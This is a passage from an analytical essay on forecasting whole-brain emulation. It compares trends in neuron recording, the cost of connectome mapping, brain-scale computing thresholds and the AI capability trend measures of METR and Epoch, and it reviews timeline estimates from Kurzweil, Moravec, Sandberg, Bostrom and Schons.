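| Stevenson's reanalysis, 2021 | 4.5–5.6 | 28–34 | 74–92 |
| xcorr, electrodes, current pace | 3.6 | 22 | 59 |
| xcorr, optical methods | about 2 | 12 | 33 |

At the two slowest rates, recording a whole human brain is about a century away. But these rows apply doubling times for electrodes to a starting point of a million neurons, which researchers recorded optically. In people, surgeons have to use electrodes. According to *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and can pick up roughly 300 to 1,200 neurons. Starting from 1,000 neurons, a human brain is 26 doublings away, or about 160 years at six years per doubling.

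Optical methods could form a separate, faster series. The blog xcorr estimates that their doubling time is slightly under two years, which it attributes to cheap sensors developed for phones and telecommunications. At that pace, optical methods would reach 86 billion neurons in the late 2050s, though the blog warns that more data could change this estimate a lot.

The main physical problem, which better sensors do not solve, is that brain tissue scatters light. A microscope can follow neurons near the surface, but to reach deeper ones researchers have to remove or damage the tissue above them. The method also requires genetically altered neurons, which ethical and technical limits largely rule out in people. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording all 86 billion neurons in a human brain will never be possible. If they are right, growth in optical recording is the early part of an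 S-curve that will level off far below that number.

### What the number of neurons leaves out

A neuron can fire many times a second, so a slow recording of a million neurons misses much of their activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore multiply the number of neurons recorded by how often each is usefully measured, counting at most 200 measurements per second. On this measure, recording has improved about 100-fold since 2008, doubling every 2.6 years. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of their work, instead gives fivefold growth per decade since the 1980s, or a doubling every 4.3 years.

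The measured growth in neuron recording depends heavily on the speed assumed for the largest recordings. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that electrodes in the 1980s could record about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. He estimates that today's best optical methods record a million neurons about 20 times a second, while Zanichelli and colleagues put recordings of that size at about once a second. The improvement over forty years is therefore 20,000-fold by Schons's estimate or 1,000-fold using the slower speed. Measuring every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would require 17.2 trillion measurements a second. If growth continued at the same rate, reaching that would take about 55 more years using the faster speed or 96 using the slower one.

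Progress in recording neurons in one animal may not carry over to another, even a much simpler one. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, yet the best recordings cover about half of them. A crawling worm twists into loops, and its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, so software loses track of the neurons. In young zebrafish, which are transparent, researchers have recorded about 80% of the neurons, but they have not reached 90% in any animal.

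Researchers might not need to record every neuron. Schons hopes that AI could learn from small samples how a neuron's shape, connections and molecules determine its activity, and then infer the activity of unrecorded neurons. Encouragingly, Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength. But nobody has shown that such inference works for a whole brain, and the inference would also require a detailed wiring map.

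### From a preserved brain to a wiring map

A complete map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections is called a connectome. Most laboratories produce one in five steps:

1. They preserve the brain with chemicals as the animal dies, remove it and stain it with heavy metals, which make the cell membranes visible.
2. They cut it into slices, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick.
3. They image every slice with an electron microscope. Each voxel has to be about 10 to 20 nanometres wide, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres across.
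4. Software aligns the images into a three-dimensional volume and traces each neuron from one image to the next.
5. People proofread the result. They rejoin neurons that the software has split into pieces and separate neurons that it has merged.

Proofreading takes so much work because a neuron runs through so many images. With images 20 nanometres apart, a nerve fibre one millimetre long crosses 50,000 of them. If the software makes a mistake in 0.001% of steps from one image to the next, it has a 61% chance of following the whole fibre correctly. For a fibre one centimetre long, the chance falls below 1%.

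The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 the cost of mapping a mouse brain by these methods. The figures below are from E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that develops mapping technology.

| Step | Estimated cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $0.3 billion | 1–4% |
| Aligning and tracing | $0.8 billion | 4–10% |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 86–95% |

The estimate assumes about 100,000 person-years of labour, or about three hours per neuron at 2,000 hours a year. The hardest neurons take much longer. Zanichelli and colleagues cite about 40 hours for the nearby branches of one large neuron in the mouse cortex, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a typical fruit fly neuron.

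### The cost of mapping one neuron

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, of *C. elegans*, in 1986. They traced its neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed images, because their computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, could not handle the task. The project took about 15 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or about $5 million in total.

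In 2024, a large collaboration published a map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Schons puts the cost at about $214 per neuron, or $30 million in total. The estimate for recent work on larval zebrafish, which have about 100,000 neurons, is about $100 per neuron. That figure is less certain than the others because proofreading was still under way.

The chart in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* extends this decline to about $1 per neuron by 2030. It is based on only these three projects and experts' estimates of current costs. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that establishing a precise historical trend in reconstruction methods is not feasible, because projects differ in computing power, image quality and mapping goals.

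The 2030 value is an engineering estimate, not a line fitted to past costs. Schons says the projections come from his team's budget for mapping mouse brains, which assumes a five-year project, $50 million in microscopes and 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If little proofreading is needed, equipment and other upfront costs come to $150–250 million, and each map costs another $30–90 million. Spread over several mice, the total could fall below $50 million per brain, or about 70 cents per neuron.

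This comparison makes the decline look steeper than it is, because each historical figure is the cost of one pioneering project, while the 70-cent figure is based on using the same equipment for several maps. Under the same budget estimate, the first mouse brain would cost $180–340 million, or roughly $3 to $5 per neuron, which would still be a huge improvement.

### What the past pace implies

Between 1986 and 2025, the cost fell from $16,500 to $100, a factor of 165. It halved 7.4 times in 39 years, or about once every 5.3 years. To reach $1 by 2030, the cost would have to fall another 100-fold in five years, halving every nine months. The price of DNA sequencing once fell at about that rate, but after laboratories had adopted new machines.

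Using only the first and last projects may understate the recent pace, because mapping made little progress between the worm and the 2010s. If the cost had stayed at $16,500 until 2010 and then fallen steadily to $100, the halving time would be about two years, still much longer than nine months. The fruit fly and zebrafish figures alone suggest a halving time of 11 months, but this compares two species over a single year.

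To map a mouse brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron must fall to about $14. To map a human brain for $100 billion, it must fall to about $1.16. The table shows when each pace would reach those costs, starting in 2025 from either $100 per neuron, the zebrafish estimate, or $1,000, which Schons gives as typical for rodents.

| Halving time | Mouse map, from $100 | Human map, from $100 | Mouse map, from $1,000 | Human map, from $1,000 |
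|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 years | 2040 | 2059 | 2057 | 2077 |
| 2 years | 2031 | 2038 | 2037 | 2045 |
| 9 months | 2027 | 2030 | 2030 | 2032 |

The higher starting cost is more realistic for both maps, since human neurons are at least as hard to trace as mouse neurons. Using it delays the projected human map by 18 years at the historical pace, but by only about two years if costs halve every nine months. Schons still put the cost for small animals at about $100 per neuron in 2026, whereas the nine-month pace would bring it to about $16 by the end of that year.

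Even the historical pace has a wide margin of error. Three points are too few to measure the yearly noise, but Farmer and Lafond's results suggest a standard deviation of about 0.12 for a technology that improves this slowly. With 39 yearly changes as data, their formula gives a 95% range for 2059 that extends a factor of about 14 above and below the central forecast. If the starting cost is $100 per neuron, a human map that year could cost anywhere from about $7 billion to $1.4 trillion. The true range is wider, because nobody has 39 yearly figures.

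### Comparing neurons across species

The cost per neuron also depends on the animal. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's but 10,000 times the volume, so researchers have to image about 20 times as much tissue for each neuron. A human brain requires about twice as much imaging per neuron as a mouse brain. Comparing costs across species therefore has much the same problem as Kurzweil's chart of scanner resolution, which joined different kinds of machine.

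The remaining task looks much harder when cost is measured by volume instead of by neuron. A fruit fly's brain has a volume of about 0.05 mm³, so its map cost about $600 million per cubic millimetre. A mouse brain is about 500 mm³, so a $1 billion map would have to cost at most $2 million per cubic millimetre. That is a 300-fold reduction, compared with a 15-fold reduction in cost per neuron. For a $100 billion human map, the reduction is about 7,000-fold by volume and 180-fold by neuron.

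Past progress looks faster when measured by cost per synapse. The worm's map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses and cost roughly $1,000 per synapse. The largest detailed map of mouse tissue, from the MICrONS project, covers one cubic millimetre and contains 523 million synapses detected by software. Schons says the project cost $100 million, including recordings of neural activity, which works out to about 19 cents per synapse. The cost per synapse has therefore halved about every 3.2 years since 1986. However, people have fully proofread only about 2% of the neurons in the mouse map, so this compares a checked map with a largely unchecked one.

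No single unit suits the whole process of mapping a brain's wiring, because imaging costs depend mostly on volume, while proofreading costs depend on how many mistakes the software makes along each neuron's branches. A fair trend would track the cost of mapping the same kind of tissue to the same standard, but there is barely any such data for mammals yet. In the largest human sample, about one cubic millimetre, researchers have fully proofread 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

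### Automated proofreading, expansion and barcodes

The best argument for a faster decline is that software is taking over the most expensive step. In May 2025, Google Research presented PATHFINDER, an AI system that generates many ways of joining pieces of a neuron and uses a second network to identify the results with plausible shapes. It was trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, on high-quality images, it let a person proofread 84 times as much tissue per hour.

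If the gain applied to a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost $80–250 million instead of $7–21 billion. Imaging and tracing would cost as much as before, so by Amdahl's law the total would fall by a smaller factor, from $8–22 billion to about $1.2–1.4 billion. That is about $17 to $19 per neuron, close to the per-neuron cost of a $1 billion mouse map but far above $1.

Tracing now takes less computing time too. According to Schons, processing a mouse brain scan on 1,000 GPUs would have taken 226 years in 2022, and better software and chips have since cut this to one or two years. Electron microscopes are also becoming more efficient. Harvard Gazette's *Want to speed brain research?* (2026) describes a method from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which AI guides the microscope so that it works more like a human eye.

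Expansion microscopy could replace electron microscopes altogether. Researchers embed tissue in a gel that swells in water, enlarging the tissue up to 20 or even 40 times, so an ordinary light microscope can show details that were previously too small to see. In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used a version called LICONN to trace neurons in mouse tissue about as accurately as with electron microscopy. E11 Bio expects such methods to match the resolution and speed of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost.

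E11 Bio is developing protein barcodes. Its researchers genetically alter neurons so that each makes a random combination of about 20 proteins, which antibodies reveal in different colours. Two neuron fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same neuron, even if a slice between them is missing. E11 Bio expects the barcodes, together with cheaper imaging and tracing, to cut the cost of a whole-brain map at least 100-fold. This forecast comes from the technology's developer, and nobody has yet tested it on a whole mammalian brain.

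Barcodes also have limits. Twenty proteins, each present or absent, allow about a million combinations, so nearly 70 of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share each one. Software could often tell these neurons apart by their positions. Getting the barcodes into the neurons is harder, since one virus that can carry them through the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells. Only living neurons can make the proteins, so researchers cannot add barcodes to a human brain donated after death.

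*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) judged that electron microscopy was the most reliable near-term way to image a whole mouse brain, but that a competing pipeline based on expansion microscopy was likely fairly soon.

### Imaging time, data and missing molecules

Once software does most of the proofreading, imaging becomes the main obstacle for large brains. An electron microscope with 91 beams can scan about 200 million voxels a second, allowing for interruptions. At that speed, 20 microscopes would take about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning it would take one microscope about 190,000 years, or 19,000 microscopes about a decade.

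The Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million. Scaling that estimate by volume gives $480–720 billion for a human brain, so imaging alone would cost several times the $100 billion budget. Even if proofreading were free, imaging would have to become at least five to seven times cheaper to make the human map affordable.

The data would also be hard and expensive to store, though this is probably not a decisive obstacle. At 10 nanometres per voxel, a mouse brain produces about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes). A human brain produces more than 2,000 times as much, which is over a tenth of one estimate of the world's digital storage capacity in 2025. Compression can shrink the images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the data for a human brain to about 20 exabytes.

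It is less clear whether a cheap map would contain enough information. Electron microscope images are grey and show few of the molecules that determine how a synapse works or which chemical signals a neuron responds to. Expansion microscopy can show these molecules with coloured labels, but each extra colour requires more imaging, and 30 colours produce 30 times as much data as one. Nobody yet knows how many labels an emulation needs, though Schons warns that it could be hundreds. Part of a fall in cost per neuron could therefore come from making maps that leave out essential information.

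Current projects still work at a much smaller scale. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. That timetable fits a halving time of around two years better than one of nine months.

### Scanning a whole human brain

A rough engineering estimate from 2026 is based on the speed of existing microscopes instead of the past trend. The LICONN microscope took 6.5 hours to image 0.001 mm³, so it would need about 900,000 years to image a human brain. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate one thin layer of expanded tissue at a time, already scan about 56 times as fast, but not at the resolution a wiring map requires. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's detail, 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year. The microscopes would cost about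 $3–4 billion at current prices, and preparing the tissue would take 1,000 to 2,000 people.

Schons's estimate for the first human map is much higher, at about $100 billion, which he got by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by about 1,000. His estimate covers the entire process at current equipment prices and assumes that proofreading is almost fully automated. The $3–4 billion estimate covers only the microscopes, which nobody has yet built to the necessary standard, and more rounds of staining would raise it. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 25, which is about as much as the cost per neuron falls in 25 years at the historical pace.

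## Turning the trends into a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster sets a threshold and works out when the curve will cross it. For exponential growth the calculation is short:

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / present level)

If the computing that $1,000 buys doubles every two years, a task that needs 1,000 times today's amount is about ten doublings, or 20 years, away. For a brain-scale computer, today's amount and the doubling time are known at least roughly, but the amount needed is much less certain.

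In 2001, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His fitted formula reaches that value late in 2023, the year he gave for $1,000 of computing to match a human brain.

### How much computing a brain needs

Moravec started instead from a part of the nervous system whose job engineers already knew how to program. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) describes the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, as detecting edges and motion in about ten images per second, each with a million points. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14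 instructions per second, 1/200 of Kurzweil's figure.

The method is less exact than it looks. In the 1980s Moravec had also started from the retina, but he scaled up by number of neurons instead of by volume and got 10^13. Both versions assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation as the retina, per neuron or per unit of volume, and that programs can do that computation as efficiently as they can do the retina's.

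*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) collected other estimates. The lowest, also scaled up from the retina, starts at 10^12 operations per second. The highest is 10^28, from a theory that protein filaments inside each neuron do the computing. Much of this spread comes from disagreement about what a computer has to reproduce. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom therefore calculated the computing required and the year in which $1 million would buy enough of it to run the model in real time.

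| What the model reproduces | Operations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Each neuron's firing | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| The same, with chemical concentrations | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

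One column of dates assumes that computing per dollar rises tenfold every 6.4 years, and the other assumes every 3.7 years. At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most of the invited experts thought an emulation would need one of the three middle levels. Those levels differ by a factor of ten million.

Even two models of the same general kind can lie far apart. For the row on each neuron's firing, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed ten times as many connections as Kurzweil, five times as many updates per second and ten operations per update. Together these assumptions raise his figure 500-fold, to 10^19. (Their table gives 10^18, apparently a slip.)

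Since then, actual prices have been between those the two trends projected. At the end of 2025, $1 million spent on average AI chips bought a peak of about 9 × 10^16 operations per second at 16-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's price data. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the same sum will buy 10^18 operations per second in the early 2030s, more than a decade after the supercomputer trend's date and about a decade before the other trend's date.

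### What an error in the threshold costs

Kurzweil wrote that threshold estimates higher or lower than his "by orders of magnitude" would shift his dates by relatively few years. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly estimated that a tenfold error would shift the date by about five years. The table tests this claim at three doubling times: Kurzweil's, and Epoch AI's newer and older estimates for AI hardware.

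| Error in the threshold | Doubling every year | Every 1.7 years | Every 2.46 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 200-fold (Moravec to Kurzweil) | 8 years | 13 years | 19 years |
| 1,000-fold | 10 years | 17 years | 25 years |
| 10-million-fold (the workshop's range) | 23 years | 40 years | 57 years |

The reply works for small errors and fast growth. On Kurzweil's accelerating curve, a 1,000-fold error delays the date by only eight and a half years, from late 2023 to 2032. But at the rates hardware has achieved, the same error delays it by 17 to 25 years, and the uncertainty about the right level of detail is much larger than 1,000-fold. The reply also holds only if growth continues until computing reaches the threshold. If computing follows an S-curve, it may level off before it reaches a higher threshold.

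The threshold may also concern the wrong resource. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips now limit large brain simulations more than arithmetic does. Schons estimates that simulating a human brain with very simple model neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs, which would still spend most of their time moving data. At the 2025 price of an Nvidia H100, they would cost about $520 million. That cost would have to halve nine times to reach $1 million. This would take about 15 years if the cost falls with the price of arithmetic, but 72 years if it falls with the price of memory, because memory per dollar on Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled only every eight years.

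A rich project doesn't have to wait, because spending 1,000 times as much buys about the same increase in computing power as ten doublings. The hardware for a simple model would cost half a billion dollars, which is small beside the estimated cost of mapping a human brain. A project that could pay for the map could therefore already afford the hardware, and cheaper chips would do little to bring the date forward.

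### Why the slowest technology sets the date

An emulation needs a computer, a sufficiently detailed scan and a working model of how neurons respond and change. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) adds a simulated body and environment. The body and environment are probably the easy part, since Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing environment would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what emulating the brain would take.

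A simulation from 2024 illustrates what happens when computers are ready but brain scanning is not. It had as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, but was not an emulation of one. Researchers at Fudan University in China ran it on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of simulated time. They had no wiring map, so they estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain. They also cut the synapses to about 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

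The mouse is a cleaner test. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a mouse brain needs about a thousandth of the computing power of a human one. On that estimate, $1 million would buy enough hardware to model its firing neurons by 2008 or 2023, depending on the trend. The 20 GPUs that Schons estimated for a simple model now cost about half a million dollars. Both dates have passed, but nobody has emulated a mouse brain.

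Needing several technologies also makes the likely date later than needing only one. Suppose that the computer, the scan and the neuron model are each equally likely to become ready in any year from 2030 to 2060, independently of one another. Each has a 50% chance of being ready by 2045, but the chance that all three are is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 13%.

| Year | Chance that one given technology is ready | Chance that all three are ready |
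|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 33% | 4% |
| 2045 | 50% | 13% |
| 2050 | 67% | 30% |
| 2054 | 80% | 51% |
| 2060 | 100% | 100% |

The median for the complete emulation is therefore about 2054, nine years later than the median for each part. A forecaster who averaged the three dates would miss this delay.

The delay depends on assuming that the three technologies arrive independently. If one cause, such as a large increase in funding, always brought all three in the same year, the median would stay at 2045. The real arrival dates are probably partly correlated, because better scans help researchers build better neuron models.

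If one technology lags far behind the others, it alone determines the median date. Suppose the neuron model could instead arrive in any year from 2040 to 2080. By 2060 the computer and the scan are certain to be ready and the neuron model has an even chance of being ready, so the median is 2060. Faster progress in computing would not change it.

Sandberg and Bostrom recognised this problem and did not predict dates for scanning or neuroscience. They noted that a mass market pays for better computers, whereas few people work on the technologies that only emulation needs, such as automated reading of cell types and synapses from images. They considered these specialised technologies the hardest to forecast. They concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrical models are detailed enough, but they based this on the hardware trend and assumed that the other parts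 would keep up. They expected the main obstacles to be computing power and funding for scanning facilities. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider the shortage of biological data a more fundamental limit than hardware.

### Sandberg's simulation

Six years later, one of the two tried to put all the parts into a single calculation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios. Each scenario went through these steps:

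1. Draw a level of detail, centred on detailed electrical models, and look up the computing it requires.
2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Draw a future for computing prices by fitting an S-curve to a random resample of historical data, and find when the budget buys enough.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 in which serious scanning research begins, then add about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, for the scanner to work.
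5. Draw a much more uncertain delay, with a standard deviation of 30 years, for the neuroscience.
6. Take the latest of the three dates.

The median was 2064, and only 2.4% of the successful scenarios came before 2040. Sandberg repeated the calculation with an older dataset from Nordhaus, and again with a plain exponential in place of the S-curve.

| Computing trend | Median date, if emulation arrives | Middle half of dates | Scenarios where computing never suffices |
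|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main dataset | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Plain exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | none |

The medians are easy to misread because they leave out scenarios that never produce an emulation. With Nordhaus's data, computing never becomes good enough in 51% of scenarios, so there is no median date when every scenario is counted. In the main version, counting the failures moves the median from 2064 to around 2070.

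The economist Robin Hanson objected to the S-curve in *Computing Cost Floor Soon* because it forces the cost of computing towards a floor, which Sandberg's projected costs nearly reach by about 2040. The plain exponential has no floor, yet it puts emulation half a century later because it follows the slower average growth over the whole historical record, while the S-curves reflect the faster growth after 2000. The shape of the curve and the data behind it therefore affect the date more than almost anything Sandberg assumed about brains.

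Computing was the last technology to arrive in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in only 8%. Scanning's share is small because in step 4 Sandberg treated it as an engineering project on the scale of the Human Genome Project, with no limit on cost. Under his assumptions, a scanner is ready around 2040 on average. At the historical rate of decline in mapping costs, however, the cost of mapping a human brain would fall to $100 billion only between 2059 and 2077, so scanning should probably be last in a much larger share of the scenarios.

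Sandberg warned that his results were in many ways a combination of his own guesses, and they are most useful for seeing which guess matters. If computing power is the last requirement to be met, researchers will emulate smaller animals first and the public will have years of warning. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come suddenly after decades of apparent failure, with enough cheap hardware already available to run many emulations at once.

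### Kurzweil's hardware dates

Kurzweil's essay predicted that a supercomputer would reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2010 and that a personal computer would do so around 2020. His list of dates gives 2023 for the personal computer.

The supercomputer arrived about three years late, which is a good result for a forecast made nine years ahead. Kurzweil mentioned that IBM expected its Blue Gene machine to deliver 10^15 calculations per second by 2005, but the first computer to reach that speed was Roadrunner, in 2008. At the growth rate Sandberg and Bostrom measured for the world's 500 fastest computers, the remaining 20-fold increase would take until 2013, and China's Tianhe-2 passed the required speed that year.

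A looser reading would make the forecast early instead of late. Kurzweil's 100-fold reduction for neural-network calculations would lower the requirement to 2 × 10^14 ordinary calculations, well below Roadrunner's speed. But he compared Blue Gene's ordinary calculations directly with the full 2 × 10^16, so he used the stricter reading himself.

The claim about $1,000 of computing was much less accurate. The table compares several thresholds with the average AI chip bought, using peak speeds and the price of the chip alone, in roughly year-2000 dollars.

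| What counts as a calculation | Needed per $1,000 | Achieved, start of 2023 | Achieved, start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 2 × 10^16 | 1/300 | 1/120 |
| One 8-bit operation | 2 × 10^16 | 1/150 | 1/60 |
| One-hundredth of an 8-bit operation | 2 × 10^14 | 65% | 165% |
| One 8-bit operation, Moravec's threshold | 10^14 | 130% | 330% |

If one 8-bit operation counts as one calculation and performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the average chip will reach that level around 2036, about 13 years after the later of Kurzweil's two dates. Under the assumptions in the third row, the forecast is only a year or two late, but those assumptions are the least defensible because they apply his 100-fold discount to arithmetic that is already cheap.

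Moravec's forecast of the 2020s, in *When will computer hardware*, has held up better, mostly because his threshold was so much lower than Kurzweil's. Going by the last row of the table, cheap machines had the necessary computing power by early 2023. An 8-bit operation does less than a processor instruction, but the margin should cover the difference, since at the recent pace $1,000 should buy about 17 times his requirement by the end of 2029.

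### Human-level AI without brain scans

Kurzweil's best-known date, 2029 for human-level AI, needs separate assessment because it is a forecast about what machines can do. In his 2005 book he tied it to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in a written conversation. With three years left, the date looks far more plausible than it did when Aaronson put human-level AI centuries away.

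The AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks that learned from text, images and computer-checked exercises. Their developers built them without scanning or copying a brain, the route Kurzweil favoured in his 2001 essay. Schons compares these systems to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings.

In the same essay, Kurzweil predicted progress on that other route too, writing that computers would be able to read and understand documents by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all of the world's literature. This was a very good description of how developers would train language models, and the timing was not far off. He also expected maps of every neuron and synapse in the human brain by the third decade, which ends in 2030, but researchers have not yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

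The success of AI supports Kurzweil's claim that enough computing would make neural networks far more capable, but it is weaker evidence for his curve of computing per dollar. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar improved by about 49% a year, which is consistent with those figures, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, better value for money supplied about a quarter of the growth, and higher spending, which a curve of computing per $1,000 leaves out, supplied the rest.

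Reaching the threshold also did not show when human-level AI would come. A supercomputer passed Kurzweil's figure in 2013, and nothing like human intelligence appeared that year. The largest AI data centre now has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, or 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second at 16-bit precision. That is enough for 75,000 brains by Kurzweil's estimate, but only about a seventh of what one brain requires in a model that tracks the electrical state of each part of every neuron.

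The success of AI is hardly evidence for the scanning trend, because developers achieved it without a brain scan. It may even have weakened the case for funding such a scan, since a company can now build a capable machine without copying a brain. Researchers who want to understand or preserve a brain would still need to copy it.

### Capability trends in AI forecasting

Many current AI forecasts extend measured trends in what AI systems can do, so they don't depend on an estimate of how much computing a brain needs.

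One such measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. If a forecaster placed a milestone 28 points above today's best score, it would be two years away at the first rate and almost five at the second.

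METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks that AI can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of doubling about every four months since 2024. The best model at the time managed tasks that took people about an hour. A month of work is roughly 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings from one hour, so AI would reach it in a little over four years at the slower pace and two and a half years at the faster one.

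These forecasters face many of the same choices as the people who charted computing prices:

- **Record holders.** Both trends follow the best models, so they show what is possible before they show what is typical.
- **The starting point.** Beginning the index trend in September 2024 captures a real change of method but leaves only about two years of data. METR's two doubling times also differ mainly in where the fit begins.
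- **The unit.** A point on the index has no meaning outside it, whereas an hour of work does. But an hour of programming may be a poor guide to an hour of nursing or laboratory work.
- **The threshold.** METR found that requiring 80% success instead of 50% made the tasks about five times shorter. Nobody knows which index score or task length would amount to human-level AI.

Kurzweil's reply about orders of magnitude works much better here than it did for hardware. When a quantity doubles every seven months, a fivefold error shifts the date by 16 months, and a 1,000-fold error shifts it by less than six years. A change in the pace could still upset such a forecast, as could a test that leaves out something the milestone requires.

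### Emulation timelines in 2026

Forecasts for brain emulation reach much further ahead and have no comparable record of measured progress to extrapolate from. Schons expects a convincing emulation of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he suggests that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

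| Forecast | First human emulation | What the date depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Before 2050 | Computing trend; electrical models are detailed enough |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Median 2064 | S-curve for computing; only scenarios that succeed |
| Metaculus forecasters, September 2025 | Median 2073, range 2041–2204 | Individual judgement |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s, possibly 20–50 years later | Funding and success with small animals first |

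The Metaculus figure, which appears beside the question *If a whole human brain is successfully emulated by 2100* (Metaculus, 2019), combines the judgements of 173 people on a public forecasting site. Its median falls within Schons's range of delays. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, also puts human emulation a few decades away. However, it reports on the work that Schons led and an Allen Institute researcher co-wrote, so it is not independent support.

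Schons's central dates require mapping to progress faster than its historical average. The McGovern Institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cites an estimate that the wiring map of a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years. Most or all of the 2030s would then pass before anyone could build the emulation. For the human map to be affordable by the mid-2040s, the cost per neuron would have to halve about every two years, starting from the present cost for rodents.

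AI could shorten these timelines, and Schons expects it to speed up some steps enormously. But he doubts that the gains will multiply across the whole process, because chemistry and physics limit how fast chemical preparation, slicing and imaging can go. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* similarly estimates that even if AI far beyond the human level arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would take at least about a year, because researchers would still have to test the method on mice and then scan a human brain.

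All these dates depend on what counts as an emulation. Schons expects the first ones to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any one person's memories or personality. Many existing models hold the strength of every connection fixed. Such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form new memories. Schons considers changing connections essential to a true emulation. Measuring the rules by which connections change is harder than mapping them, because today's mapping methods destroy the tissue and capture each synapse only once.
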